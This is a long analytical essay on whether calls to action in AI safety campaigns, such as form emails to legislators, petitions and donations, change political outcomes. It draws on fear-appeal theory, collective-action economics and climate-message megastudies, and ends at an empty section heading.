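# Calls to Action in AI Safety Campaigns: Does Asking People to Write to Legislators or Donate Change Outcomes?

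## What campaigns ask people to do, and what it would mean for the asking to work

AI safety campaigns try to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence by informing the public and putting pressure on governments and companies. Many focus on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most domains, because they think it could cause human extinction. Their videos, articles and advertisements increasingly end with a call to action, a request that the audience do something specific, such as write to a legislator, sign a statement or give money. Awareness-only content carries the same warning without asking for anything. Whether the request adds anything to the warning is an empirical question that depends on whether it leads more people to act and whether their actions change what people in power do.

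Suppose a viewer in Britain finishes a YouTube video about AI risk and follows its link to *Write to your MP*, a tool run by ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. The viewer enters a postcode, and the tool identifies their Member of Parliament, generates an email and sends it. ControlAI says this takes under a minute. The email is meant to get the MP to sign the organisation's campaign statement.

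### How the contact tools work

American versions are longer, since an American has several representatives at once and the tool has to find all of them. The Center for AI Safety's *Take Action on AI* page sets the request beside a short passage on superintelligence and human survival, so a visitor who has seen no video still gets some of the warning. (The center, CAIS for short, is a research and advocacy non-profit in San Francisco.) The form itself, the Center for AI Safety's *Reach Your Officials About AI*, works like this:

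1. The visitor chooses which offices to contact.
2. The visitor enters an email address and a zip code, and a home address too if state representatives are on the list, because one zip code can straddle several state districts.
3. The visitor picks the issues that matter most, and the tool adapts the draft to them.
4. The visitor previews the email and edits it, or leaves it alone.
5. CAIS sends it on the visitor's behalf.
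6. A thank-you screen offers buttons for sharing the form, and CAIS follows up with news of further ways to take part.

The *Contact your Legislators* form from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) finds the user's representative and senators and drafts a message about unsafe AI development, without asking the user to choose a topic. The user can edit the message before sending it. If an office replies, FLI also forwards the reply to the user's email address.

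The campaign's draft matters because a user who edits nothing sends it as written. Food & Water Watch's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a page by an environmental group, displays its draft in full. The draft quotes the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, lists three provisions of a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, and ends with fields that the software fills with the sender's name and address. It also misspells Anthropic twice and describes the bill as "to be introduced soon", although the introduction above the draft describes the sponsors as already introducing it. Anyone who sends the draft unedited sends these errors too. This is roughly what a legislator's office sees when it receives a form message (one that the campaign writes and many people send with little or no change), and an aide who has read one copy will recognise the next.

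The same form collects a name, street address and email address, and offers to sign the sender up for emails and recurring text messages. So each message also gives the group a supporter it can ask again. A request to write today might lead to a phone call or a donation months later, which a count of messages would miss.

### The steps, from a signature to a regular gift

Signing takes the least effort. A coalition of online creators launched Team Human's *#TeamHuman* page in October 2026. Visitors add their name, email address, country and postcode to a two-sentence call for an international slowdown, and CAIS has promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. After signing, visitors see a link to further steps that take more effort.

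Form messages come next, and their appearance may not reflect how much effort the sender made. With ControlAI's *Mail your MP*, the user again only types in a postcode, but the campaign prints and posts a physical letter. Where no automatic tool exists, ControlAI's *Write to your representative* supplies a finished email that users must copy, address and send themselves, so sending the same text takes noticeably more work. *Make your voice heard on AI Safety*, a page for German and EU voters, offers different actions depending on how much time visitors have. Those with three minutes are directed to ControlAI's pre-written message, while those with longer can put a question to a politician on Abgeordnetenwatch, a German website where anyone can read the question and the answer.

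Writing in one's own words takes thought, and some tools supply part of the text. PauseAI, a grassroots network that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, offers an *Email Builder* in which the writer picks a concern and a request, then replaces placeholders by hand and adds something personal. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, tells readers to write the whole message themselves. It advises them to say that they are constituents, explain what worries them and how it affects them, make one specific request and ask for a reply. It thinks form letters count for much less.

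A phone call may take no longer than an email, but the caller has to speak to a stranger, usually from a short script, and that probably deters people more than the time involved. ControlAI's *How You Can Help* gives a single estimate of one to three minutes for emails, letters and calls. 80,000 Hours expects calls and visits to stand out more as AI-written email fills legislators' inboxes.

PauseAI's *US Lobbying Guide* tells volunteers to allow four to six weeks between asking a legislator's office for a meeting and attending it, and to spend some of that time studying the legislator's committees, past statements and priorities. Its sample agenda runs for half an hour: five minutes of introductions, ten on the problem (with a personal story), five on the request and ten on questions. The volunteer will most likely meet an aide, and the request should be something the aide can take back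 to the office, such as whether the member will co-sponsor a named bill. The volunteer then sends a thank-you email the same day and another message after two weeks, and perhaps has a second meeting a month or more later.

Donating is hard to compare with the other steps because it costs money, while they take time. Future of Life Institute's *Protect what's human* asks for donations, which can be single gifts, at the end of a long list of other steps. Humans in Control, a grassroots group that wants to make AI an issue in the 2028 American presidential election, asks for small recurring donations to broaden its donor base, as well as larger multi-year commitments. A monthly gift is a different decision from a single one because it continues until the donor stops it. The group also seeks an ongoing commitment of time from volunteers who will lead a team and keep coming back.

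Most organisations ask for several of these actions at once. PauseAI's *Take action* page lists joining, donating, emailing, protesting, lobbying, leafleting and signing petitions. This makes the effect of "a call to action" harder to measure, because two campaigns that each include one may be asking for things that differ a hundredfold in effort.

### From open letters to mass appeals

In 2023 the typical appeal was an open letter that drew its influence from its signatories. On 22 March FLI published a letter calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. CAIS followed with a one-sentence statement, signed by leading researchers and the heads of the main AI companies, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Tens of thousands of members of the public signed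 FLI's letter, but it asked the laboratories to act, not the public.

Tools for contacting legislators had few users at first. In April 2025, ControlAI's *Write to your MP* showed just over 150 users. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. Its signatories ranged from the Duke and Duchess of Sussex to Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Famous signatories still mattered, but FLI also asked its newsletter's readers to sign the statement and share it.

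By 2026, reaching a large audience had become a goal in itself. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a drive to reach the general public through sponsored posts and partnerships with influencers, including the YouTube presenter Hank Green. In *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), Ekō invited people to join what it hoped would be the largest public campaign on AI in history, reasoning that a long list of names gives lawmakers a mandate. According to the Center for AI Safety, the creators behind Team Human published videos and asked their followers to sign. Requests also became more specific. Food & Water Watch's *Congress* petition, for example, cites the House and Senate numbers of the Sanders–Casar bill.

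### Four links between a video and a decision

ControlAI assures its supporters that every call, email and letter "makes a massive difference". For that to be true of messages which a video prompts, four things have to go right one after another, and the expected result is their product:

$$E = R \times a \times n \times d$$

Here $R$ is the number of people reached, $a$ is the share of them who act, $n$ is the share of those acts that the recipient notices, and $d$ is the average change in the probability of the desired decision per noticed act. $E$ is the expected number of decisions changed. Because the terms are multiplied, $E$ is zero if any of them is zero.

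Each term needs a counterfactual, that is, an account of what would have happened without the call to action.

- **People reached.** Some of the audience would have seen the content anyway, and a request might itself alter how far a video travels. Subscriber totals are a poor guide to this term. Team Human's creators have more than 300 million subscriptions between them, and Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) rightly cautions that these are neither distinct people nor signatures.
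- **Share who act.** Some viewers would have written unprompted. Only the rest count towards the effect of asking. It also helps to keep people and messages apart, since one person who fills in one form may contact several offices; ControlAI (2026) reports about five messages for every person who used its British and American tools.
- **Acts noticed.** An office that has already logged fifty emails on a subject may learn nothing from the fifty-first. A petition works differently again, because the office receives one list with a number on it and notices all the signatures or none.
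- **Change in a decision.** The legislator may have intended to support the bill all along, or something else may have persuaded him or her. ControlAI briefs British parliamentarians in person while constituents email them, so an MP who signs its statement could be responding to the meeting, the emails, both or neither.

For donations, the last two terms need different definitions. The third is the share of the money that is new to the cause, since a donor might otherwise have given the same amount later or to a similar group. The fourth is what the extra money lets the organisation do that it could not do before.

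Treating the terms as independent is tempting and can mislead badly, because a request changes the kind of act as well as the number. Take some invented figures. A video reaches 100,000 people. Without a request, 0.1% of them write to a legislator in their own words, and offices notice half of those 100 letters, so 50 get through. With a request and a form, 1% act, but all 1,000 send the form message and offices notice only 5% of them. That is 50 again. The request has multiplied the number of acts by ten and gained nothing. If the original 100 ignore the form and go on writing their own letters, the total is 95 (50 letters and 45 forms), and the request has nearly doubled what gets through. So the effect of asking is a difference between two products:

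$$\Delta E = R_1 a_1 n_1 d_1 - R_0 a_0 n_0 d_0$$

where 1 marks the version with the request and 0 the version without it. A campaign's tally of messages sent gives the number of acts in the first product and says nothing about the second.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

People who say that calls to action work may have any of three comparisons in mind.

The *ask comparison* compares the same content with and without a request. A researcher might show two random groups the same video, add an appeal to write to Congress at the end of one version, and count who writes. Any difference is due to the request, because everything else is equal. But the result is specific to that content. In November 2026, rcc (2026) criticized *Do not accept*, a campaign film and website from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *rcc's Shortform*. According to rcc, the film stirs feelings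 about human extinction and then asks viewers to help stop superintelligence, without explaining why superintelligence would lead to extinction. If that is right, we could learn little about requests in general from a poor response to the film's request.

The *package comparison* contrasts showing people content that includes a request with showing them nothing. It suits a funder deciding whether to pay for a campaign, but it cannot separate the effect of the request from that of the warning. A video could have a large effect even if the request contributed nothing, or did some harm that the rest of the video outweighed.

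The *action comparison* is between action and no action. The researcher starts with the recipients, for instance by arranging for constituents to contact some legislators and not others, and compares how the two groups vote. This gives evidence about the last two terms of the chain, but not about whether a video can produce such contacts.

Only the ask comparison can answer the question in the title, and only if researchers follow it through to a decision. A direct test would show the video with the request in some districts and without it in others, then compare what the districts' legislators did. This would be hard to do well because there are few legislators, each has many reasons for a vote, and online videos can spread between districts. The practical substitute is to multiply the increase in acts from an ask comparison by the effect per act from an action comparison. This is valid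 only if the acts are alike. For example, the effect of constituents' phone calls can't be used to estimate the effect of viewers clicking through a form.

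## Theories of why an ask should or should not turn concern into action

Psychologists give two reasons to expect a request to increase the share of viewers who act. A warning can frighten people without showing them how to respond, which a request can do. People also fail to do things they intend to do, and a request can help by settling the details of how to act. Most of the objections come from economists and political scientists, who doubt that a single viewer has enough reason to act, or that a legislator learns much from a viewer who does.

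### Fear, with and without something to do

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, proposed the extended parallel process model in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992) to explain why frightening messages fail. Witte argued that fear by itself leads people to reject a message, and that persuasion depends on how serious they judge the threat to be and whether they think they can do anything to avert it. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) sets out the steps.

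People first judge how bad a harm would be and how likely it is to reach them. If it seems trivial or remote, they don't go on to consider how to respond. Witte's example is radon, a gas that causes lung cancer. In 1988 American health authorities announced that 80 million households should test for it. The tests were simple and cheap, but few people responded because they didn't think their own homes were in danger.

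If the threat does seem serious, people judge whether they can take the recommended step (self-efficacy) and whether it will help (response efficacy). As long as their perceived efficacy is greater than the perceived threat, they try to control the danger by changing what they think, intend or do. Once the threat outweighs it, they try to control their fear instead, by denying the threat, avoiding thinking about it or deciding that the message is manipulative.

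Witte calls the point where the balance tips the critical point. When efficacy is high, people never reach it and a more frightening message produces more action, but when efficacy is low, they reach it at once. The case that matters most to campaigners is moderate efficacy, where action rises with threat and then collapses, so a very frightening video could do worse than a milder one. Witte drew these curves to illustrate the theory, and she said nobody had yet explored the critical point.

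Human extinction is about as severe as a threat can be and would affect everyone, so a viewer who believes the warning will perceive a very high threat. How the viewer responds then depends on efficacy. Witte lists fallout from nuclear weapons among the hazards that combine high threat with low efficacy, along with radioactive waste and DNA technology, though she admits that her scheme doesn't fit the research on risk perception perfectly. Superintelligence probably belongs in the same group. When a message gives no information about efficacy, people rely on what they already believe, and few people believe they have any influence over what AI companies build. On this model, a video about extinction that only raises awareness is close to the worst possible design.

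A request can more easily convince viewers that they are able to act than that their action will help. A tool that needs only a postcode leaves little doubt that the viewer can send the email, but the viewer may still doubt that an email will help to prevent extinction. Witte's standard example of a good response is sunscreen, which protects the person who puts it on. An email protects people only if a long series of other things happens, most of which the viewer won't see. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, a study of students, restates the model with the condition that efficacy information be clear and credible. A promise that every message makes a massive difference is clear but may not be credible. A campaign would do better to explain how earlier messages led to a meeting or a signature, if they did, and to ask the viewer to judge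 what a few thousand people can do together.

The model also needs to be applied with care outside health. Witte classes angry protests by people who live beside a nuclear reactor as a way of controlling fear, along with denial, but protest is one of the actions PauseAI asks people to take. Witte built the model mainly for risks that people can reduce through their own behaviour, and it has no obvious place for citizens who reduce a risk by putting pressure on someone else. Its prediction about efficacy may well apply to politics, but its list of bad responses does not.

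Health researchers disagree about whether fear appeals work, but they agree much more widely that telling people how to face a threat helps. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* cites three meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) in support. Fear is also a poor predictor of what people will do, so a campaign that wants a particular act should name it. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* cites psychologists who point out that a frightened person might sell shares, listen to the weather report or start running.

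### From meaning to write to writing

A viewer convinced by a video may intend to write to an MP. In the psychologist Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, such an intention is the most immediate cause of an act, and it depends on the person's attitude, sense of what others expect and sense of control. But people don't act on many of their intentions because they forget, put the task off or don't know where to start. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer proposed a partial remedy called an implementation intention, a plan that specifies when, where and how to act, so that the chosen moment serves as a reminder.

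"When this video ends, open the link, type your postcode and press send" gives the viewer a specific moment to act, which "Do something about AI" does not. Because that moment is immediate, the viewer has nothing to remember. A plan matters more when the viewer has to wait. Someone who watches on a Saturday night can't reach a legislator's office until Monday, so a request for a phone call should specify the hour and include the number and the script.

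Planning when to act is harder when the threat is extinction, because it has no date. A smoker can choose a day to quit, but a person worried about superintelligence can always put off writing until next month with no visible penalty. A campaign can tie its request to a legislative deadline, such as a committee vote on a named bill. Even then, a plan only helps people who already intend to act. It doesn't help viewers who think writing is futile, because they lack response efficacy, the belief that an action will work.

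### Why write if others will?

A law that prevented human extinction would protect people who never wrote to anyone. The economist Mancur Olson made this the central problem of *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). In a large group, each member gets the benefit whether or not he or she helps to produce it, and one member's help makes almost no difference, so a self-interested member lets the others do the work. In symbols, a person acts only if

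$$pB > c$$

where $p$ is the probability that this one act changes the outcome, $B$ is the value of the outcome to the person and $c$ is the cost of acting.

Invented figures show how the argument works and where it is weak. Suppose $p$ is one in 100 million and the viewer values their own survival at 10 million dollars. Then $pB$ is 10 cents, which is less than most people's time is worth for even a one-minute email. Now suppose the viewer also cares about 70 million fellow citizens, each one ten-thousandth as much as themselves. That adds 70 billion dollars to $B$ and raises $pB$ to about 700 dollars, so even slight altruism is enough to make the email worth writing. But if $p$ is one in a trillion, the same altruist's email is worth 7 cents. So for a threat to everyone, the free-rider problem depends less on selfishness than on whether the act could plausibly matter.

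Olson's remedy was the selective incentive, a reward that only participants receive. Campaigns can offer some of these, such as company, recognition and the feeling of having done one's part. They can also reduce $c$, as the contact tools do. News that thousands of others have already written could discourage people from writing, because one more email seems less necessary, or encourage them, because the whole effort seems more likely to succeed.

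Free riding reduces action whether or not a video contains a request, so it doesn't show that requests are useless. It suggests that a request will work best where it makes acting easier, and that its effect will shrink as the act takes more effort or money. For example, it is much harder to persuade people to donate monthly than to fill in a form.

### Small public acts and larger private ones

Rewarding supporters with public recognition is risky. Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza studied whether token support, a display that takes almost no effort or money, such as joining a Facebook page, leads to more substantial help. They concluded that charities may be mistaken to expect this of public tokens, according to *Slackers unite* (2013), a University of Chicago summary of their work. One explanation is that a public display already makes a good impression, so the supporter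 has less reason to do more. Someone who gives the same token in private has no one to impress, and may take the act as evidence of their own values. The researchers advise charities to make token support more private, or to draw attention to the values supporters share with the cause.

An email to a legislator is fairly private, since normally only the office sees it. A signature on a published list is less private, and a button that posts "I just wrote to Congress" to the sender's friends makes a private act public. If the finding applies to AI campaigns, they should ask for the next step before they show the share button.

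Governance Across Borders' *Online slacktivism* (2014) describes the Save Darfur cause on Facebook, whose members were less likely to donate than people who receive appeals by post, 2% to 8% of whom typically give 10 to 50 dollars. Members' activity also fell quickly. This shows only that people who joined with one click gave little. Although people often read the case as proof that joining substituted for donating, most members might have given nothing if the page had never existed.

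Campaigners reply that small steps recruit people for larger ones. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect, in which someone who has agreed to a small request is more likely to agree to a bigger one later, perhaps to be consistent. The campaign also now has the person's email address. Substitution and recruitment act on groups of very different sizes, as another invented example shows. Out of 10,000 viewers, 10 would have donated unprompted. A petition gets 500 signatures, including theirs, and signing satisfies half of the 10, so the campaign loses 5 donors. It then writes to the other 490 signatories, and 2% of them give, adding about 10 new donors. Through substitution, a campaign can lose only the people who would have helped anyway, and they are usually few. But they may be the most valuable people in the audience, and losing one volunteer who would have led a local group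 could outweigh many small gifts.

### Whether a request costs viewers

An explanatory video is easy to share with anyone. If it ends by asking viewers to write to Congress, some may take it for party politics or advertising and leave early or not share it. They would sometimes be right about the advertising, since campaigns do pay for sponsored posts. Naming a bill also associates the request with the politics of the bill's sponsors. The Sanders–Casar bill comes from two politicians on the left, so a Republican viewer could reasonably see an appeal for it as partisan.

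Climate campaigns offer loosely related evidence. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, summarises one study in *Climate Action Outreach by Democrats in an Online Network in the USA*. Democrats in the study were willing to recruit others to email Congress, and more willing when they expected to influence like-minded people. If viewers share AI videos in the same way, a request might spread widely but reach mainly one party's voters, so that legislators of the other party hear nothing. However, AI risk may divide Americans by party less than climate change does. FLI's 2025 statement, for example, attracted signatories from opposite ends of politics.

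The placement of the request also matters. Viewers who stop watching at a request in the last thirty seconds have already seen the warning, so the campaign loses only their shares and any reach the platform's algorithm takes away because they left early. A request in the first minute could drive viewers away before they see the warning.

### What a legislator learns from a message

Political scientists call attempts to influence legislators by mobilising the public, rather than by meeting legislators privately, outside lobbying. For *Outside Lobbying*, Kollman interviewed more than ninety interest-group leaders and policy makers on issues from North American trade to housing for the poor. He found that leaders usually appeal to the public when they think their position is already popular. They do so to exploit existing support rather than to manufacture the appearance of it, though he describes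 important exceptions.

One view treats outside lobbying as a signal of salience, meaning how much voters care about an issue compared with other issues. Legislators don't know how salient an issue is, and every interest group tells them that voters care a great deal about its issue. A pile of letters is better evidence because each letter takes time to write, and people who don't care about the issue are unlikely to spend that time.

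Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a district has 70,000 voters, of whom 1,000 care strongly about AI. When writing takes an hour, 5% of those who care write, and so does 0.01% of everyone else. The office receives about 57 letters. If nobody in the district cared, it would receive 7, so the staff can easily tell the two situations apart. If a campaign then launches a one-click tool, and 20% of those who care and 1% of everyone else use it, the office receives 890 messages. It would still receive 700 if nobody cared, and slightly heavier advertising could account for the difference. The staff now receive nearly sixteen times as many messages but are much less able to tell from them what voters care about.

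*How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* (Cluverius, 2017) makes a similar argument about email and tests it in a survey of state legislators. The volume of messages had no effect on how legislators responded on prominent issues, and more messages made their response worse on less prominent ones. This is discouraging for AI campaigns if AI risk is still a minor issue for most voters, although the survey records what legislators report, not how they vote. Cluverius thinks legislators now use trust instead of cost to judge what a message is worth.

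Language models have since made even long, individual letters easy to produce. In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent state legislators some 32,000 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, an early language model. Legislators replied to 17.3% of the students' emails and 15.4% of the model's, according to *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (2023). At that time a message that took little effort could pass for one that took a lot, which helped the sender. That advantage should fade as offices learn to suspect every message. Davey complains in *The Slop Gap* (2026), an essay for the group ThinkLabour, that writing to an MP used to take time and some knowledge of government, and no longer does. One Labour MP's office has stopped answering "click to write to your MP" campaigns so that it can concentrate on individual letters, according to UA.News' *British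 institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints*, which cites The Guardian. An office may still count the messages it doesn't answer.

There are two arguments for messages that take little effort to send. An office that has never received an email about superintelligence learns something from the first twenty, however little effort they took. And a campaign that can produce a thousand messages in a week has shown that it is organised, which a legislator may want to know even if the senders care little. But rival groups can do the same. Congressional Management Foundation's *Advocacy organizations are focusing on ease and efficiency when lobbying Congress* describes a cycle in which congressional staff give groups a reason to generate ever more messages, to the neglect of the issue itself. In 2019, one trade association with millions of members sent no national appeal for emails and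 instead relied on 535 trained members, one for each state and district, who met their legislators or arranged to call them. A campaign could similarly use a video to find the few viewers willing to do something more demanding.

### How much reach a request can afford to lose

A request that loses viewers can still be worth making, and a short calculation gives the limit. All the figures are invented. A video without a request reaches 100,000 people, and 0.2% of them write a letter of their own, which makes 200 letters. With a request, 1% of viewers act, but the video loses a fraction $L$ of its audience. If $v_0$ and $v_1$ are the average values of an act without and with the request, the two versions do equally well when

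$$L^* = 1 - \frac{a_0 v_0}{a_1 v_1}$$

If every act is a letter and all letters are equally valuable, $L^*$ is 80%. The video could lose 80% of its viewers, and the remaining 20,000 would still write 200 letters.

That is too generous, because most people who respond to a request will send the form. Suppose a form message is worth a quarter as much as a letter. If the 0.2% still write letters and another 0.8% send forms, the break-even loss falls to 50%. If the letter writers switch to the form too, it falls to 20%. In that case, if a form is worth less than a fifth of a letter, the request does harm even when it loses no viewers.

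The viewers who do nothing may count for something too. They might mention the subject to a friend or remember it at an election. Let $w$ be the value of reaching one viewer, measured in letters. The condition becomes

$$L^* = 1 - \frac{a_0 v_0 + w}{a_1 v_1 + w}$$

With $w$ at 0.01, so that reaching a hundred people is worth one letter, the limits are much tighter:

| Response to the request | Break-even loss if only acts count | Break-even loss if 100 viewers are worth one letter |
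|---|---|---|
| 1% write their own letters | 80% | 40% |
| 0.2% write letters, 0.8% send forms | 50% | 14% |
| 1% send forms | 20% | 4% |

So a group can accept a large loss of audience if it mainly wants letters, but very little if it mainly wants to inform the public. The calculation assumes the viewers who leave are typical. If they are the ones least likely to write, the campaign loses fewer acts than the table shows. If they are mostly from one party, it may lose the constituents an undecided legislator would listen to.

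### Predictions

These theories disagree in places that evidence can reach.

1. If Witte is right, a frightening message should produce more action with a request than without one, and the gain should be larger when the message explains why the step would work. A request that people find easy but pointless should add little.
2. If the problem is the gap between intention and behaviour, a specific time and method should raise the number of completed acts much more than the number of people who say they intend to act. The gain should be greatest for calls and meetings.
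3. Free riding predicts that the share who act will fall steeply as the cost rises, from signatures to forms to calls to regular gifts.
4. If tokens replace costlier help, people whom a campaign asks to sign publicly should later give less than similar people whom nobody asked. If small steps recruit, they should give more. A comparison of signatories with non-signatories can't settle this, because signatories cared more to begin with.
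5. If a request makes a video look partisan or paid, viewers should share it less than the same video without one, and the drop should be largest among people who don't support the party associated with the request.
6. The signalling account predicts that legislators respond more to one personal call or letter than to one form message, and that each form message counts for less as more groups adopt the tools. It would be in trouble if an office responded to a thousand identical emails as it does to a thousand letters.

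## Experiments on audiences: writing, signing and giving

In the experiment closest to the question, *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior*, Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965) gave people messages about tetanus that aroused different amounts of fear. Some people also received a specific plan for getting a tetanus shot, while others received only a general recommendation to get one. The researchers then compared people's attitudes and intentions with what they did.

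More fear improved people's attitudes toward vaccination and strengthened their stated intentions to get a shot, but it didn't get more of them vaccinated. The specific plan did, although nobody acted without some fear. More fear changed attitudes but not behaviour, probably because people can approve of vaccination without any effort, while getting the shot means finding out where to go and making time for it. More fear doesn't make either of those easier.

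Everyone in the experiment received a recommendation, so it compares a precise request with a vague one and has no group that heard only a warning. The result also carries over imperfectly to AI campaigns, because a tetanus shot protects the person who gets it and takes only one trip. An online contact tool already contains most of a plan, so the result applies mainly to requests for calls and meetings.

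Witte predicted that frightening messages work only when they come with a response people believe in, but few studies have properly tested this by measuring behaviour. According to *Fear the Flu, Not the Flu Shot*, a study of vaccination among college students, as few as six studies in nearly seventy years of research on fear appeals had varied threat and efficacy independently, assigned people at random and measured what they did.

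### Seventeen climate messages and a video about knots

Climate researchers have run much larger experiments. A megastudy tests many messages at once on a single pool of people, which makes the results easier to compare than those of separate studies. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) had 31,324 participants, all US residents. The researchers invited experts to submit messages, received 60 and tested 16 interventions, plus an exercise that had done well in earlier work, in which people wrote a letter to a child about the future. A control group watched a video on how to tie knots. Each of the 18 groups had about 1,740 people.

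Everyone, including the people who had just learned about knots, then received the same requests in random order. Only two of the outcomes were acts the researchers could observe directly.

| Outcome | What the researchers recorded | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to a representative | Real text, which they forwarded | 41% |
| Donation from a $10 bonus | Real for 100 people drawn at random | 49% |
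| Newsletter sign-up | The participant's own report | 22% |
| Petition | The participant's own report | 19% |
| Sharing a video | Stated willingness | 16% |
| Supporting climate-friendly candidates | Commitment | 68% |
| Attending a march | Commitment | 65% |
| Starting a conversation | Commitment | 65% |
| Leaving a bank that funds fossil fuels | Commitment | 73% |

The share of people counted as committed overstates their commitment to marching. People rated their commitment from 0 to 100, and although 65% of the control group counted as committed, the average rating was only 38. Nobody checked whether any participants marched.

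To compare messages, the researchers put all the outcomes on the same scale and averaged them into a public, a political and a financial score. One message did best on both the public and political scores, raising them by 10 and 6 percentage points. Because the scale mixes acts with ratings, a rise of 10 points doesn't mean that ten more people in every hundred acted. The message that did best on the financial score raised it by 6 points and described American nature as pure and sacred, and climate change as a stain on it.

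The message that did best on the public and political scores was about whether action works. Participants were asked whether sharing a video, writing to an official, donating or marching could help, and those who doubted it were corrected. They were also told that the Sunrise Movement, a climate campaign, had helped advance policies in a major American law, and that taking part brings happiness and friends. In follow-up experiments, the argument about effectiveness and the emotional part each did worse alone than the two did together.

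This supports the idea that a request needs to explain credibly why the step would help. However, the message discussed almost exactly the acts that the researchers then requested, and it told doubters they were wrong, so some participants may simply have learned which answers the researchers hoped for. The evidence about how the message worked has a similar weakness. Belief in one's own effectiveness statistically accounted for about half of the effect on the public score, but the researchers measured that belief after people had acted or declined, when those who had just written a letter had a reason to say that letters work.

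A message that paired frightening forecasts with a promise that collective action could keep them from coming true raised the political score by 4 points, a reasonably good result. Campaigns about extinction probably resemble this message most. The study didn't test the frightening forecasts alone, so we can't tell what the promise contributed.

### The letters that reached a representative

A patriotic message increased letter writing the most. It presented climate change as a threat to the American way of life and asked people to write about why conserving the country's resources is patriotic. It raised the odds of writing a letter by 27%, equivalent to an increase from 41% of people to about 47%. It was not among the best messages on any of the three combined scores, so a campaign that chose its message by those scores would have missed the one that seemed to produce the most letters.

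The supplement to Goldwert and Vlasceanu's *A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions* reports results for each act separately. Before any correction for the number of tests, three messages raised letter writing and three lowered it. Chance alone would produce about one such result in seventeen comparisons, so at least some of these differences look real. Letter writing fell most after the exercise of writing to a child, when about 37% of participants wrote to their representative.

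But much of this difference may come from people who quit before reaching the requests. In the control group, 1,383 of 1,739 people reached them, compared with 1,529 of 1,743 in the patriotic group. The published letter rates appear to count people who quit as not having written. Among those who reached the requests, roughly 52% of the control group and 54% of the patriotic group wrote a letter, a gap that chance could easily produce. The apparent harm from writing to a child also disappears. Only 1,194 of 1,733 people finished that exercise, and about 53% of them wrote to their representative.

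A campaign does care about people who leave early, because they send nothing. A message that holds its audience is therefore better, even if it makes nobody more willing to write. But the size of that advantage depends on how dull the alternative was, and four compulsory minutes about knots is easy to improve on. A campaign choosing between two videos about AI would want to compare them with each other.

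Dropout can also make a message look more effective than it is. Writing to a child produced the largest rise in reported petition signing, with odds 29% above the control group's. Those figures seem to leave out people who never reached the petition, and people who finished the demanding writing task were probably already more committed than average.

In the control group, 41% of people wrote a letter and about 34% wrote one supporting climate action, so nearly one letter in five did not support it. A request that reaches the general public will mobilise some opponents. Form messages largely avoid this because the campaign supplies the text. The message about whether action works had no clear effect on how many people wrote, but it raised the share of people who wrote in support from about 34% to about 38%.

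The standard for a letter was also low. The researchers discarded anything under ten characters and used GPT-3.5, an older language model, to check that the rest expressed a clear view, even a brief one. They forwarded the letters without the senders' personal details unless the text included them, so offices received something closer to anonymous comments than to the letters that 80,000 Hours recommends.

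The order of the requests also mattered. People were 8.8 percentage points less likely to engage with a request on the eighth page than with one on the first, and the decline was steeper for letters and donations. Goldwert and colleagues suggest putting demanding requests early or making fewer of them. If a campaign page lists seven actions, supporters may be less likely to take the last ones.

Many of the messages raised advocacy among Democrats, but most had little effect on Republicans. The appeal to purity was an exception, raising Republicans' financial score by 7 points. Attitudes to AI may not divide so neatly by party, but an average over everyone could still hide a message that works on only one party's supporters.

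Two weeks later the researchers invited everyone back and found no difference in advocacy between any message and the control. Only about a quarter of the participants returned, too few to rule out a lasting effect. A campaign can't assume that one message will keep supporters acting, though it can ask them again.

### An effortful task in 63 countries

An earlier tournament gives more reason for caution about asking people for demanding acts. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The best intervention for each outcome raised belief in climate change by 2.3%, support for climate policy by 2.6% and willingness to share information by 12.1%. None increased people's effort on a tedious task that got real trees planted, and several reduced it.

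Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues (2024) describe this kind of task in *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*. Participants who chose to take part searched sets of numbers for particular combinations. The control group had read a literary passage. As in the American megastudy, everyone had the chance to act, so the experiment tested whether a climate message made people more willing to do so.

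The message that aroused negative emotions increased sharing the most. A campaign could easily mistake a frightening video that spreads widely for a success, even if it made nobody more willing to do anything tedious. Several interventions reduced tree planting, which is harder to explain. They may have tired people or made them feel they had already done their part.

Still, scanning numbers is an odd proxy for political action, because it is dull and takes concentration, while emailing a legislator takes a minute and is clearly connected to the cause. The result is a better guide to requests for sustained volunteer work than to requests to fill in a form. Several messages in the American study also raised donations, so people do sometimes respond to a message by acting at a cost to themselves.

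A message's popularity is a poor guide to whether it works. Sinclair and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, found that telling people the size of their carbon footprint failed to motivate them, although major environmental agencies promote this approach. However, according to Goldwert and colleagues, their study relied on people's stated intentions.

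### Conversations that end with a petition

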